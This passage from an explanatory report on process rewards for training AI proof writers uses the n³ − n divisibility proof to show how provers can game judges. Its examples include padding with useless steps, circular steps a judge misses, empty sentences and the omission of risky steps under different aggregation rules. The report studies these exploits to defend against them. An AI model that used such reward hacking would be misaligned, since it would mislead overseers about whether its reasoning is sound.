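# Step-by-step rewards for proof tasks and how to keep them from being gamed

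## Proof tasks, step-by-step rewards and reward hacking

Step-by-step rewards, or process rewards, train AI models to reason by scoring the reasoning itself, usually with one score per step, instead of giving a single score for the finished work. They suit mathematical proof because one bad step can invalidate the whole argument. But training pushes a model towards whatever raises its score, and the score can rise without the proofs improving, a known problem that researchers call reward hacking.

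The prover is the model being trained to write proofs. The judge is whatever scores the prover's work, which may be a person, another trained model or a program.

### What a proof task is

In a proof task, the prover receives a statement and must give an argument that establishes it. A small example, used from here on, is to prove that 6 divides n³ − n for every integer n. For n = 2, 3 and 4, n³ − n is 6, 24 and 60. A standard proof takes four steps.

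1. Factor: n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1), a product of three consecutive integers.
2. One of any three consecutive integers is divisible by 3, so 3 divides the product.
3. One of any two consecutive integers is even, so 2 divides the product.
4. 2 and 3 share no factor greater than 1, so 6 divides the product too.

A program can grade the exercise "find the remainder when 17³ − 17 is divided by 6" by comparing the prover's answer with a key. This doesn't work for a proof that 6 divides n³ − n, because the problem already states the conclusion and every attempt, good or bad, ends with it. A person or a program has to check the steps that lead to it.

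According to *Proof-RM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), that reading means checking that the theorems the proof cites are correct and useful, that their conditions hold, and that their arrangement leads to the conclusion. Hard mathematics consists largely of proof tasks. Four of the six problems on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad required only a proof, and the other two required an answer and a proof.

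Rewriting proof problems as questions with short answers does not remove the difficulty, because many of these questions can be answered without a complete proof. Yang and colleagues tested three such datasets on an undergraduate with modest competition experience. On IneqMath, which turns inequality proofs into questions about a bound or a relation, the student got 84% right at one minute per question by plugging in special values. On DeepTheorem, which asks whether a theorem or a variant of it is true, the student got 70% in five minutes by looking for counterexamples. The student did worse on MathConstruct, which asks for an object with given properties, getting 40% in fifteen minutes. A prover trained on such questions would be rewarded for good guessing, and even ordinary problems graded on the final answer reward right answers reached by unsound reasoning.

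The example theorem is easy to spoil, and three spoiled proofs show what a judge is up against.

Suppose step 2 reads "one of n and n + 1 is divisible by 3". This is false for n = 1, since neither 1 nor 2 is divisible by 3. The rest of the proof is unchanged and the theorem is still true, so the ending doesn't reveal the mistake.

Or suppose step 2 reads "since 6 divides n³ − n, 3 divides it as well". Every sentence in the proof is true, but the argument is circular because it assumes the theorem it is meant to prove.

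A third prover might keep all four good steps but add, after the factoring, that "the three factors add up to 3n, which is a multiple of 3". The remark is true but useless, because three numbers can have a sum that is a multiple of 3 and a product that is not, as 1, 1 and 1 do. The proof is still valid, but longer. Adding harmless or empty steps to collect more reward is called padding.

The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who resists the claim unless the argument compels belief. Benjamin Friedman takes up this account in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). In training, the judge plays the skeptic's role, but its verdicts also change the prover, so if the judge has a blind spot, the prover will eventually learn to exploit it.

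### Where AI proof writing stands

Progress was fast in 2026. In May, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reported an agent that had resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers of new results from an internal model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Ten days later, *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) called AI "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally".

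On November 20, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude and written in Lean, the software mathematicians use most to check proofs by computer. Within a day, Lean's developers and users had certified both the statement and the proof (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology.

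### Learning from attempts

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The prover writes several attempts at a problem, and the judge gives each one a numerical reward. An update makes the high-scoring attempts more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. The method doesn't need example solutions for the prover to imitate.

It does need some notion of what counts as high. A reward of 1 means little on an exercise that the prover always solves and a great deal on one that it nearly always fails. So the update works with the advantage, which is how much better an attempt scored than a baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, takes its baseline from the other attempts at the same problem. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report in which the Chinese company DeepSeek described the training of its reasoning model R1, gives the formula:

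advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts per question, but four are enough to show the mechanism. Suppose the prover's four attempts at the n³ − n theorem are the clean proof and the three spoiled ones. A perfect judge awards 1 for a valid proof and 0 for anything else. The padded proof is valid, so it and the clean proof each earn 1, and the other two earn 0. The mean and standard deviation (dividing by four) are both 0.5, which gives the advantages in the third column.

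| Attempt | Reward from a perfect judge | Advantage | Reward if the judge misses the circularity | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean proof | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| False step | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.73 |
| Circular step | 0 | −1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Padded proof | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.58 |

The last two columns show what happens when the judge wrongly accepts the circular proof. This is a false positive, meaning a wrong step or proof that the judge lets through. The mean rises to 0.75, the standard deviation drops to 0.43, and the circular proof is reinforced exactly as strongly as the clean one. If all four attempts had failed, every reward would have equalled the mean and the prover would have learned nothing from the problem.

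The advantage then sets the size and direction of the update. Write A for the advantage of an attempt, and ρ for the attempt's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. For each attempt GRPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − βD

where clip holds ρ between the two limits and D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy. When A is positive, the first part grows as the attempt becomes more probable, until ρ reaches 1 + ε. Beyond that there is nothing more to gain, so a single lucky batch cannot drag the model very far. The βD term puts a price on drift in general.

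### Outcome rewards and process rewards

All the rewards in the table are outcome rewards, which give a single score to the finished answer or proof. They can improve a model a lot. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, with two equally weighted rewards. One was for accuracy, which for mathematics a program checked by comparing the final answer with the known one, and the other was for putting the reasoning between the right tags. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

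An outcome reward gives the whole attempt a single score, though. The false-step attempt in the table shares three of its four steps with the clean proof, but its advantage of −1 counts against those steps too. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) analysed 3,000 incorrect attempts collected during training and found at least one correct step in 88% of them. On average, the steps before the first error made up 34% of the reasoning. Longer responses contain more steps that the reward doesn't distinguish, and *Stop Summation* (2025) gives this as a reason why learning from one score per response may become inefficient.

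A process reward depends on the reasoning. For the false-step attempt, a careful judge might give 1 for the factoring, 0 for the claim about n and n + 1, and 1 for the even number. The score for step 4 is debatable, because the step follows logically from a claim the attempt never established. A process reward model (PRM) is trained to produce these scores. It can score far more steps than any team of mathematicians could read, but it makes mistakes.

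Those mistakes matter more in training than in a one-off exam. Reward hacking means that the measured reward rises while the quality it stands for stays flat or falls, and a prover could easily do this in two ways with the example theorem. If every true step earns a point, the padded proof outscores the clean one five to four, and the prover could add fifty more remarks about sums. If the judge overlooks circularity, the gain is larger, because a prover can write a circular proof of any statement, including a false one.

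DeepSeek also encountered this problem outside mathematics. In the last stage of training R1, it used a reward model that predicted human preferences, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that training with this reward for longer may lead to reward hacking.

### Written proofs and Lean proofs

The proof of the n³ − n theorem above is a written proof, in ordinary mathematical language. It relies on the reader to agree that one of any three consecutive integers is a multiple of 3. A formal proof relies on a proof assistant, which is software that checks proofs written in its own language. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, and its library, Mathlib, has over two million lines of code, according to Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*.

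Here is a complete Lean proof with three lines of argument, adapted from Lean's own textbook:

```
theorem both (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q := by
  apply And.intro
  exact hp
  exact hq
```

The top line is the formal statement, which is the theorem written in Lean. The theorem is that "p and q" holds, given propositions p and q, a proof hp of p and a proof hq of q. Each line below it is a tactic, a single command that transforms the goal. The command `apply And.intro` replaces the goal "p and q" with two smaller goals, p and q. Then `exact hp` closes the goal p and `exact hq` closes the goal q. No goals remain, so the proof is complete. If the prover had written `exact hq` in place of `exact hp`, the tactic would have failed immediately, because a proof of q does not fit the goal p.

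As the tactics run, they build a proof term, a single expression that records the whole argument. The kernel, the small core of the proof assistant, then checks the finished term. According to Lean's reference manual, a bug in a tactic therefore cannot produce an incorrect proof and can at worst cause a confusing error message. But the kernel itself can have bugs, and de Moura (2026) acknowledges in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents have found some. The formal statement can also differ from the intended theorem.

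In Lean the example theorem becomes `∀ n : ℤ, 6 ∣ n^3 - n`. Of the spoiled proofs, Lean rejects the one with the false step, because no tactic can prove that 3 divides n or n + 1. It also rejects the circular one, because a prover cannot use the goal, that 6 divides n³ − n, as a hypothesis. The proof with the useless remark about the sum 3n passes, because the remark is true and Lean checks only whether each step is valid.

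Written proofs can contain unnoticed errors, a risk that formal proofs mostly remove. About 45% of OpenAI's 722 papers came with some Lean code, and three of the papers without any have since been retracted over a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics. Formalizing proofs has also become easier. Taylor recalls that turning a research paper into Lean with AI was hard in February 2026 and produced bad code, though within a month he and a colleague had two of their joint papers in Lean. By November, the process was much easier and the code much better.

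Some major results have a complete proof in Lean but not in writing, or the reverse. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is complete, but the November 22 draft of Rubinstein's written explanation, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. For the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, the written claims go further than the Lean proof. Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, while OpenAI's six papers assert that there are infinitely many, as GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out. OpenAI also gave a second proof of the main result, which had no Lean version at first. Morrison, who helped develop the programme behind that second proof, was delighted by it in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently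 false!* (2026) and added, only half joking, "so maybe it is nonsense!"

### DeepSeek's case against process reward models

DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing R1 and gave them up. Its January 2025 report lists three difficulties in an appendix on unsuccessful attempts, and they still summarize the problem well.

One difficulty is defining a step. DeepSeek found it hard to say what a fine-grained step is in general reasoning, and the n³ − n proof shows why. One writer could factor the expression and note that one factor is a multiple of 3 in a single sentence, while another could spread step 2 over several lines, with a case for each remainder when n is divided by 3. Any reward that counts steps would treat the two proofs differently, even though the mathematics is the same.

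Another difficulty is judging whether a step is correct. DeepSeek wrote that models may not label steps well enough and that labelling by people does not scale. The circular version of step 2 would be a fair test for either kind of labeller, because the sentence is true and a labeller can only see its fault by remembering what the proof is meant to show.

The last is reward hacking. Once a model does the scoring, the report says, training "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining the PRM takes extra computing and complicates the whole process. For the same reason, DeepSeek did not use trained reward models, whether they scored steps or outcomes, for R1's reasoning tasks.

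"Inevitably" is a strong word for a passage that offers no measurements. DeepSeek also wrote that its failures did not show that such approaches were "incapable of developing effective reasoning models". It reported that PRMs did well at picking the best of several finished responses and at guiding a search, but that their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning were too small to justify the added computation.

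DeepSeek also reached this verdict while training R1 on problems with answer keys and program tests, so it could drop the PRM and lose little. A prover that writes proofs in ordinary language has no answer key, and at training scale its judge will almost have to be a model. The difficulties look milder in Lean, because a tactic is a ready-made step and Lean checks immediately whether it worked.

DeepSeek changed its approach before the end of 2025. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade written proofs at 0, 0.5 or 1 and used its grades as the reward for a prover. Using a lot of compute at test time, the prover scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. Because each grade covered a whole proof, they did not have to define a step.

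## What makes a step deserve reward

A judge that scores single steps instead of whole proofs needs a definition of a good step, and researchers have given three. A step can be good because it is valid, because the prover will probably finish the proof from there, or because it makes finishing more likely. These definitions mostly lead to the same judgments on a clean proof, but to different ones on the flawed and padded attempts that a prover produces in training.

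### Validity, promise and progress

A step is valid if it follows from the problem's assumptions, the earlier steps, and background facts that the reader already accepts. Validity depends only on these, so nothing the prover writes later can change it. Validity is different from truth. Step 2 of the circular proof is true but not valid, because it relies on the unproved theorem. Step 4 of the false-step proof is valid even though it relies on a false claim.

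Promise is the chance of finishing correctly from here. Write x for the problem and a₁, …, aₜ for the steps so far. The promise after step t is

Qₜ = probability that the finished attempt is correct, given x, a₁, …, aₜ

This number depends on which model does the finishing, and on what counts as correct.

Progress is the change in promise that the step brings about:

Aₜ = Qₜ − Qₜ₋₁

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that process rewards should measure progress, which is how much a step changes the chance of eventual success. This is an advantage, with the chance of success before the step as its baseline. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) hold in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that a process reward model should judge whether the current step is correct, and that a different kind of model should predict eventual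 success.

The table gives scores for the n³ − n proof and its spoiled versions. The probabilities are made up for a prover that finds a valid proof half the time when given only the statement, and a perfect judge that accepts a proof that openly withdraws and repairs a mistake.

| Step | Valid? | Promise before | Promise after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean step 1: factor into (n − 1)n(n + 1) | yes | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.30 |
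| Clean step 2: one of three consecutive integers is a multiple of 3 | yes | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.10 |
| Clean step 3: one of two consecutive integers is even | yes | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| Clean step 4: so 6 divides the product | yes | 0.95 | 1.00 | +0.05 |
| False step 2: one of n and n + 1 is divisible by 3 | no | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| Repair straight after it: "that fails for n = 1, but one of all three factors is a multiple of 3" | yes | 0.30 | 0.90 | +0.60 |
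| Circular step 2: 6 divides n³ − n, so 3 does | no | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Useless remark after step 1: the factors add up to 3n | yes | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Leap after step 1: "so 6 divides the product", with no reason | arguable | 0.80 | 0.85 | +0.05 |

The useless remark is valid, and its promise is 0.80, the same as for the factoring step that advanced the proof. If the prover's reward were the sum of one of these scores over all steps, fifty such remarks would earn 50 points for validity, 40 for promise, or none for progress.

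The false step scores 0 for validity and its repair scores 1. Their progress scores, −0.50 and +0.60, add up to +0.10, the same as the clean step 2. So a prover that makes a mistake and repairs it gets the same total progress score as one that gets the step right, as long as the trainer counts the loss as well as the gain.

The leap is hard to grade because a number theorist would accept it but a school examiner would not. Every provable theorem follows from the axioms, so if validity meant only logical consequence, a one-line proof of any theorem would be valid. For written proofs, validity must also limit how much the reader has to fill in. The labelling rubric of *VersaPRM* (2025) bases that limit on effort, so a step that takes extensive work to check counts as bad even if it is right. The rubric also has a middle grade, "OK", for steps that are correct but redundant, like the remark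 about 3n.

Some definitions mix the three. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, look for the first step at which an attempt enters a "wrong state", one from which it can no longer reach the right answer. Their model predicts h(t), the probability that step t enters such a state given that no earlier step did. The chance that the attempt is still alive after step t is then

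S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

No factor exceeds 1, so this score can never rise. If the model gave the false step a 0.7 chance of being fatal, the repaired proof could not score above 0.3, however well it continued.

### Where one step ends and the next begins

All of these scores require the proof to be divided into steps, and in practice the division is crude. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their model to put each step on its own line. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues split at blank lines. A program can find line breaks easily, but they need not match the steps of the reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, report that an annotator failed a solution because of a blank step before the final answer, though the researchers themselves would have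 passed it.

Suppose the prover splits the factoring into two lines, n³ − n = n(n² − 1) and then n² − 1 = (n − 1)(n + 1). One valid step becomes two, so a reward that counts valid steps goes up. Promise gains a new checkpoint, say 0.70, between the old 0.50 and 0.80, and a prover that collects promise at each checkpoint gains from that too. The progress scores become +0.20 and +0.10, which add up to the old +0.30. Wherever the cuts fall, the progress over a whole attempt adds up to the final promise minus the starting promise:

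A₁ + A₂ + … + A_T = Q_T − Q₀

Merging steps hides information about the individual claims. If the false claim and its repair share a step, the judge sees only the combined progress of +0.10, and the mistake doesn't show in the scores. If the false claim shares a step with the true one about even numbers, a yes-or-no label gives both a zero. Merging can also turn the leap into part of an ordinary valid step, as in "6 divides the product, since one factor is a multiple of 3 and one is even". Merging the whole proof into one step turns the process reward back into an outcome reward.

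In theory, then, a reward for progress is hard to game by splitting steps or adding padding. But the probability can't be read directly from a written proof, so a trainer has to estimate it to score the steps.

### Labels from people

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind asked annotators to find the first major mistake in a model's solutions to grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset, given a reference solution for each problem. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the right solution. Annotators therefore judged steps on promise as well as correctness, and a true step into a dead end got the same label as a false one. Every step before the first major mistake was labelled correct, and that step and all later ones were labelled incorrect. After quality checks, the researchers had 9,856 step labels on 1,560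 solutions.

The annotators agreed 92% of the time on where the first mistake was. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.915. That is slightly high because the team had already dropped annotators who disagreed too often on the same solutions. On another task, deciding whether the whole reasoning was right in solutions with the right final answer, raw agreement was 87% but kappa was only 0.34. Kappa tends to be low when nearly every item deserves the same label, so the two kappas are not directly comparable. Still, Uesato and colleagues suggest that agreement was lower on this task because a wrong final answer often comes from one clear-cut mistake, while a flawed step on the way to a right answer can be subtle. This matters for proof tasks because every attempt arrives at the right conclusion.

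Their experiments also showed why step labels might be worth paying for. When a prompted model was trained only on final answers, 12.4% of its solutions with the right answer contained a wrong step. The figure was 3.8% when a PRM trained on the human labels chose each step. The model in the second case had also started by imitating human solutions, so the difference can't be attributed to the labels alone.

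In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI did this on a much larger scale. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. A model built on GPT-4 generated the solutions. Labellers knew the final answer but saw no reference solution, so that they would not favour one route. They marked each step as positive, neutral or negative and, in the main phase, stopped at the first negative. A neutral step had to be correct, reasonable and easy to check. A positive step also had to move the solution forward, so the remark about 3n would be neutral. The labels therefore record something close to validity, along with the labellers' own judgement of progress.

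The team mostly chose to label solutions that its current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the PRM had to be wrong about at least one step in each. Only about 14% of the labelled solutions reach the correct answer. Choosing among 1,860 attempts at each of 500 held-out problems, the finished PRM picked a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems. On recent school and competition exams, with 100 attempts per problem, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes.

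Whether neutral steps counted as good or bad made little difference in these tests (78.2% one way and 77.4% the other), but it could matter a lot in training. Lightman and colleagues used the PRM only to choose among finished solutions, and never trained the model that wrote them on the scores. If neutral steps count as good, training a prover on such scores could lead it to favour them as a safe way to earn high reward. A similar problem appeared even without this training in the first phase of the project, when labellers extended solutions one step at a time. The solutions often got stuck in endless runs of neutral steps that were each reasonable but made no progress.

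### Labels from sampled completions

Human labelling is slow and expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a model to label steps. It defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, so the labels measure promise. To estimate that potential, a second model, the completer, finishes the solution from that step several times, and a program compares each final answer with the key. The soft label is the fraction of completions that get the answer right. The hard label is 1 if any of them does, and 0 otherwise.

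The method needs a problem with an answer, such as finding the remainder when 17³ − 17 is divided by 6. The answer is 0. Here are three possible first steps, with invented counts from eight completions each.

| First step | True? | Completions that end in 0 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17³ − 17 = 16 × 17 × 18 | yes | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 17³ = 4,903 | no, it is 4,913 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 |
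| 17 is one less than a multiple of 6, so 17³ is too | yes | 0 of 8 | 0.00 | 0 |

Most completions of the second step carry the error forward and end in 2, but two reach the correct answer by recalculating or finding another route, so the false step gets a hard label of "good." The third step is correct, but if the completer can't continue from it, every completion will fail and the step will get a zero.

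More sampling does not fix this. Suppose each completion has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer. The chance that at least one of eight succeeds is then 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%. The hard label is therefore wrong 57% of the time if the step is false and completions succeed by luck, and 43% of the time if the step is true but the problem is difficult.

*Math-Shepherd* checked its labels against 160 GSM8K steps that the team had labelled by hand. With four completions per step, hard labels matched the human ones 86% of the time. With more completions, hard labels matched less often, which the team attributes to false positives, while soft labels kept improving. The labels were also markedly worse when the completer's training data left out the questions being labelled, which is a handicap for a prover meant to work on new problems.

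The labels were noisy but useful. Reinforcement learning with the PRM trained on them raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, compared with 31.3% using an outcome reward model.

Progress is harder to estimate than promise because it is the difference between two noisy numbers. The clean step 2 in the earlier table raises the promise from 0.80 to 0.90. With eight completions on each side, the standard error of the difference is about 0.18, nearly twice the progress itself. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take a hundred completions on each side.

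### Labels from models and from outcomes

A model can also judge whether a step is correct. This is cheap and needs no answer key, but the labels will miss any error the model misses. They may also be least reliable when the model has to judge whether a step is useful. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models to answer questions by searching for documents, compared one model's step labels with those of a stronger model. Agreement (kappa) was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer but 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, where the labeller had to decide whether a passage added useful new information. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of that audit, and the task was retrieval rather than mathematics, but detecting padding in a proof also requires judging whether a step adds anything.

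Software can take over the labelling of steps when it can check their logic. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) turns each step of a formal-logic problem into a separate inference and checks it with Z3, an automated theorem prover.

Implicit rewards dispense with step labels altogether. The best-known method of this kind is PRIME, short for Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards. It trains a reward model on outcomes only, but in a form that divides into steps by itself. The score of a response is

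β × log(p / p₀)

where p is the probability that the reward model assigns to the response, p₀ is the probability that a reference model assigns to it, and β is a constant. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its successive words, so the logarithm is a sum, and each step's share of the sum serves as its reward.

Training checks only the total, so the split between steps can be badly wrong. *Linking Process to Outcome* makes this criticism and supports it with a test on MATH problems, where reward models guided a search by picking which partial solutions to keep. In the largest search, accuracy was 47.5% with the implicit rewards and 58.0% with an ordinary PRM trained on the same dataset. The paper was promoting a rival method. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, who were also promoting a rival method, got poor results too when they tested EurusPRM, a pair of reward models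 from the PRIME project. Both versions wrongly flagged a mistake in more than half of the flawless solutions to grade-school problems.

However, outcome labels can teach a model a surprising amount about steps. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model to predict only whether the final answer would be right. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model found it easier to recognize a correct step than to work out the answer, and warn that this may not hold for other kinds of problems.

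### How the sources compare

In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team trained similar PRMs on three kinds of labels and tested each on ProcessBench and best-of-8 selection. In ProcessBench, the PRM must identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones, so a PRM cannot do well by always or never reporting a mistake. In best-of-8 selection, the PRM chooses one of eight attempts, and only the final answer counts.

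| Source of labels | Labelled samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| A model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Sampled completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |

The ranking on best-of-8 is the reverse of the ranking on ProcessBench. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the many attempts that reach a right answer through a wrong step, which become more common as problems get harder. A strict PRM gives these attempts low scores, which reduces its best-of-8 result. The best-of-8 differences are small, and none of the three beat a simple majority vote, which scored 66.2%. ProcessBench is the more relevant test for proofs.

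Only the last two rows are a clean comparison, because the judge and the completions labelled the same solutions, while the human labels cover different ones. The sampled completions did better than the judge on grade-school problems, with an F1 of 74.0 against 60.9, but far worse on olympiad problems, with 19.4 against 39.4. On the olympiad problems, the PRM trained on completions marked only 41% of the correct solutions as correct, while the one trained on the judge's labels marked 97%. We would expect this if completions from good steps often fail because the problem is hard.

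Combining the two sources helped. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the judge and the completions agreed on where the first error was. A PRM trained on the remaining 40% or so of the data did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini, another model from that year, scored 87.9 when asked to find the errors itself, so the figures for model-written labels are weak evidence of what a judge from late 2026 could do.

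### Progress under a second model

Setlur and colleagues reject the premise of that comparison. They want a prover that learns to reach right answers, and they point out that a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to get there. Rewarding steps for being valid would discourage that exploration.

Rewarding promise has a different flaw, which is that most of a step's score can come from the steps before it. Suppose a search can keep only a few partial solutions. One continuation starts from a strong position and lowers the chance of success by 0.05, while another starts from a weak position and raises it by 0.20. Ranking by promise can still put the first ahead. Progress separates the step's contribution from its starting position.

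Measuring a step's progress by the change in the prover's own chance of success adds nothing, because reinforcement learning on the outcome already credits steps that way and produces the same update. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress by the change in a second model's chance of success. A second model that is too weak fails from everywhere, while one that is too strong succeeds from everywhere, even after a step that merely restates the question. In both cases the chance of success barely changes from step to step, so every step scores about zero.

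One simple way to make a suitable second model is to give the prover K tries and keep the best. Suppose the prover succeeds 10% of the time after a useful step and 2% of the time after a useless one from the same position, a gap of 8 points. If a perfect checker picks the best of four tries, the chances rise to about 34% and 8%, and the gap grows to about 27 points. With a thousand tries, both chances are practically 100%, so almost no gap remains. A good second model's chance of success must differ between the prover's good and bad steps, and the steps that help it must be broadly the same ones that help the prover. It need not be stronger than the prover.

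The reward for a step then adds the two quantities, with a weight α on progress:

reward = promise under the prover + α × progress under the second model

In experiments with Google's Gemma 2 models, reinforcement learning with this reward needed five to six times fewer samples than with an outcome reward model and reached more than 6% higher accuracy. Earlier automatic PRMs had improved accuracy by only 1–2%. Accuracy was measured by whether the final answer matched the key, so the result does not show that the reasoning was sounder.

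### Proofs have no answer to match

Scoring steps by sampled completions, or by progress estimated from them, requires a program that compares each final answer with a key. Every attempt at the n³ − n theorem ends with the same conclusion, so all eight completions of the circular step and all eight of the false step would match the key. Every step would get a promise of 1, so progress would be 0 from there on.

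A judge could read the completed proofs instead of just matching final answers. Each proof includes the step being tested, so a careful judge would reject any that left a false step uncorrected, and a step's promise would better reflect its validity. But the judge's mistakes could then affect every label. If it accepts one bad proof in ten, a hopeless step has the same 57% chance as before of getting a hard label of 1.

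Tu, Li and Wen (2026) ran into this problem in *H2R* with HiMath, a set of 151 exam problems, each in three linked parts, the last of which typically asks for a proof. They explain that they didn't compare against a standard PRM because the last part has no fixed answer from which to label the intermediate states, so a judge would have to assess partial proofs one by one. Their training runs already used about 4,200 judge calls, at one per response. With, say, ten steps per response and eight completions per step, that would become 336,000.

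They took their intermediate guidance from the exam itself, by putting solutions to the first two parts into the training prompts. The reward stayed at one score per response. A model compares the response with a complete human solution and gives a verdict on correctness and a mark p from 1 to 5 for the quality of the reasoning. A correct response earns

0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, p/4)

and an incorrect one earns 0, however good its reasoning looks. When Tu and colleagues removed this gate and simply added the two parts, 34.2% of incorrect responses got a reasoning mark of at least 3, the highest that the judge's instructions allowed for a wrong response. They note that a prover could exploit this by copying the claim it was asked to prove and padding it with invalid steps. Accuracy on the test problems was 39.1% without the gate and 45.7% with it, a difference of three problems out of 46. The gate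 is only as good as the verdict on correctness, which matched the human one on 19 of 20 randomly chosen responses. In each of those cases the judge had a complete solution to compare with, and for a theorem that nobody has proved there isn't one.

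## Combining step scores into one training signal

A judge that scores every step produces a list of numbers, but a training update needs an advantage for the whole attempt or for each step in it. The rule that turns the list into a reward largely determines how a prover can cheat. With the same PRM, a prover can learn to pad its proofs or to write almost nothing, depending on the rule.

### Five rules and their arithmetic

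Five rules for combining step scores are common. The sum adds the scores, and the mean divides that sum by the number of steps. The last-score rule keeps only the final step's score, the minimum keeps only the lowest score, and the product multiplies all the scores together.

Suppose a prover submits a version of the false-step proof that deals with evenness first, and a PRM gives 0.9 to the factoring, 0.9 to the even factor, 0.2 to the false claim that 3 divides n or n + 1, and 0.9 to the conclusion. The prover could also submit the same proof with five trivial remarks at the end, each scoring 0.95. A third option is a sound proof by induction, in six steps that the PRM scores less confidently at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8. A fourth is a single empty sentence, "Let us consider the problem carefully", which contains no mistake and scores 0.99.

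| Rule | Flawed proof | Flawed proof, padded | Sound proof | Empty sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.9 | 7.65 | 4.9 | 0.99 |
| Mean | 0.725 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Last score | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| Product | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.99 |

The sound proof should win every row, and it wins none.

Summing the step scores rewards padding. Under the mean, a proof no longer scores higher just for having more steps, but easy steps can still dilute a bad one. In this example, five added remarks raise a false proof's score above a true one's. Using only the last score ignores everything before the ending, and in a proof task the prover knows the ending in advance. This is less of a problem if the PRM estimates how promising the proof is so far, because the last score then depends on the whole proof, but it is then really an outcome reward.

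Padding can't raise the minimum or the product of the step scores, and good steps can't offset a bad one. But each added step can lower the reward, so the prover gains by leaving out risky steps, which are usually the hard part of the proof. The product also falls with every good step that scores below 1, so ten steps at 0.95 give a reward of only 0.60.

A reliable verdict on the finished proof would correct most of the rankings in the table. If an accepted proof earned 1 extra point, the sound proof would score 1.7 under the minimum and 1.29 under the product, and it would rank first under both, as well as under the mean and the last score. Under the sum it would score only 5.9, still below the padded proof's 7.65, because each added step raises the total and enough of them can outweigh any fixed bonus.

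### Sums and padding

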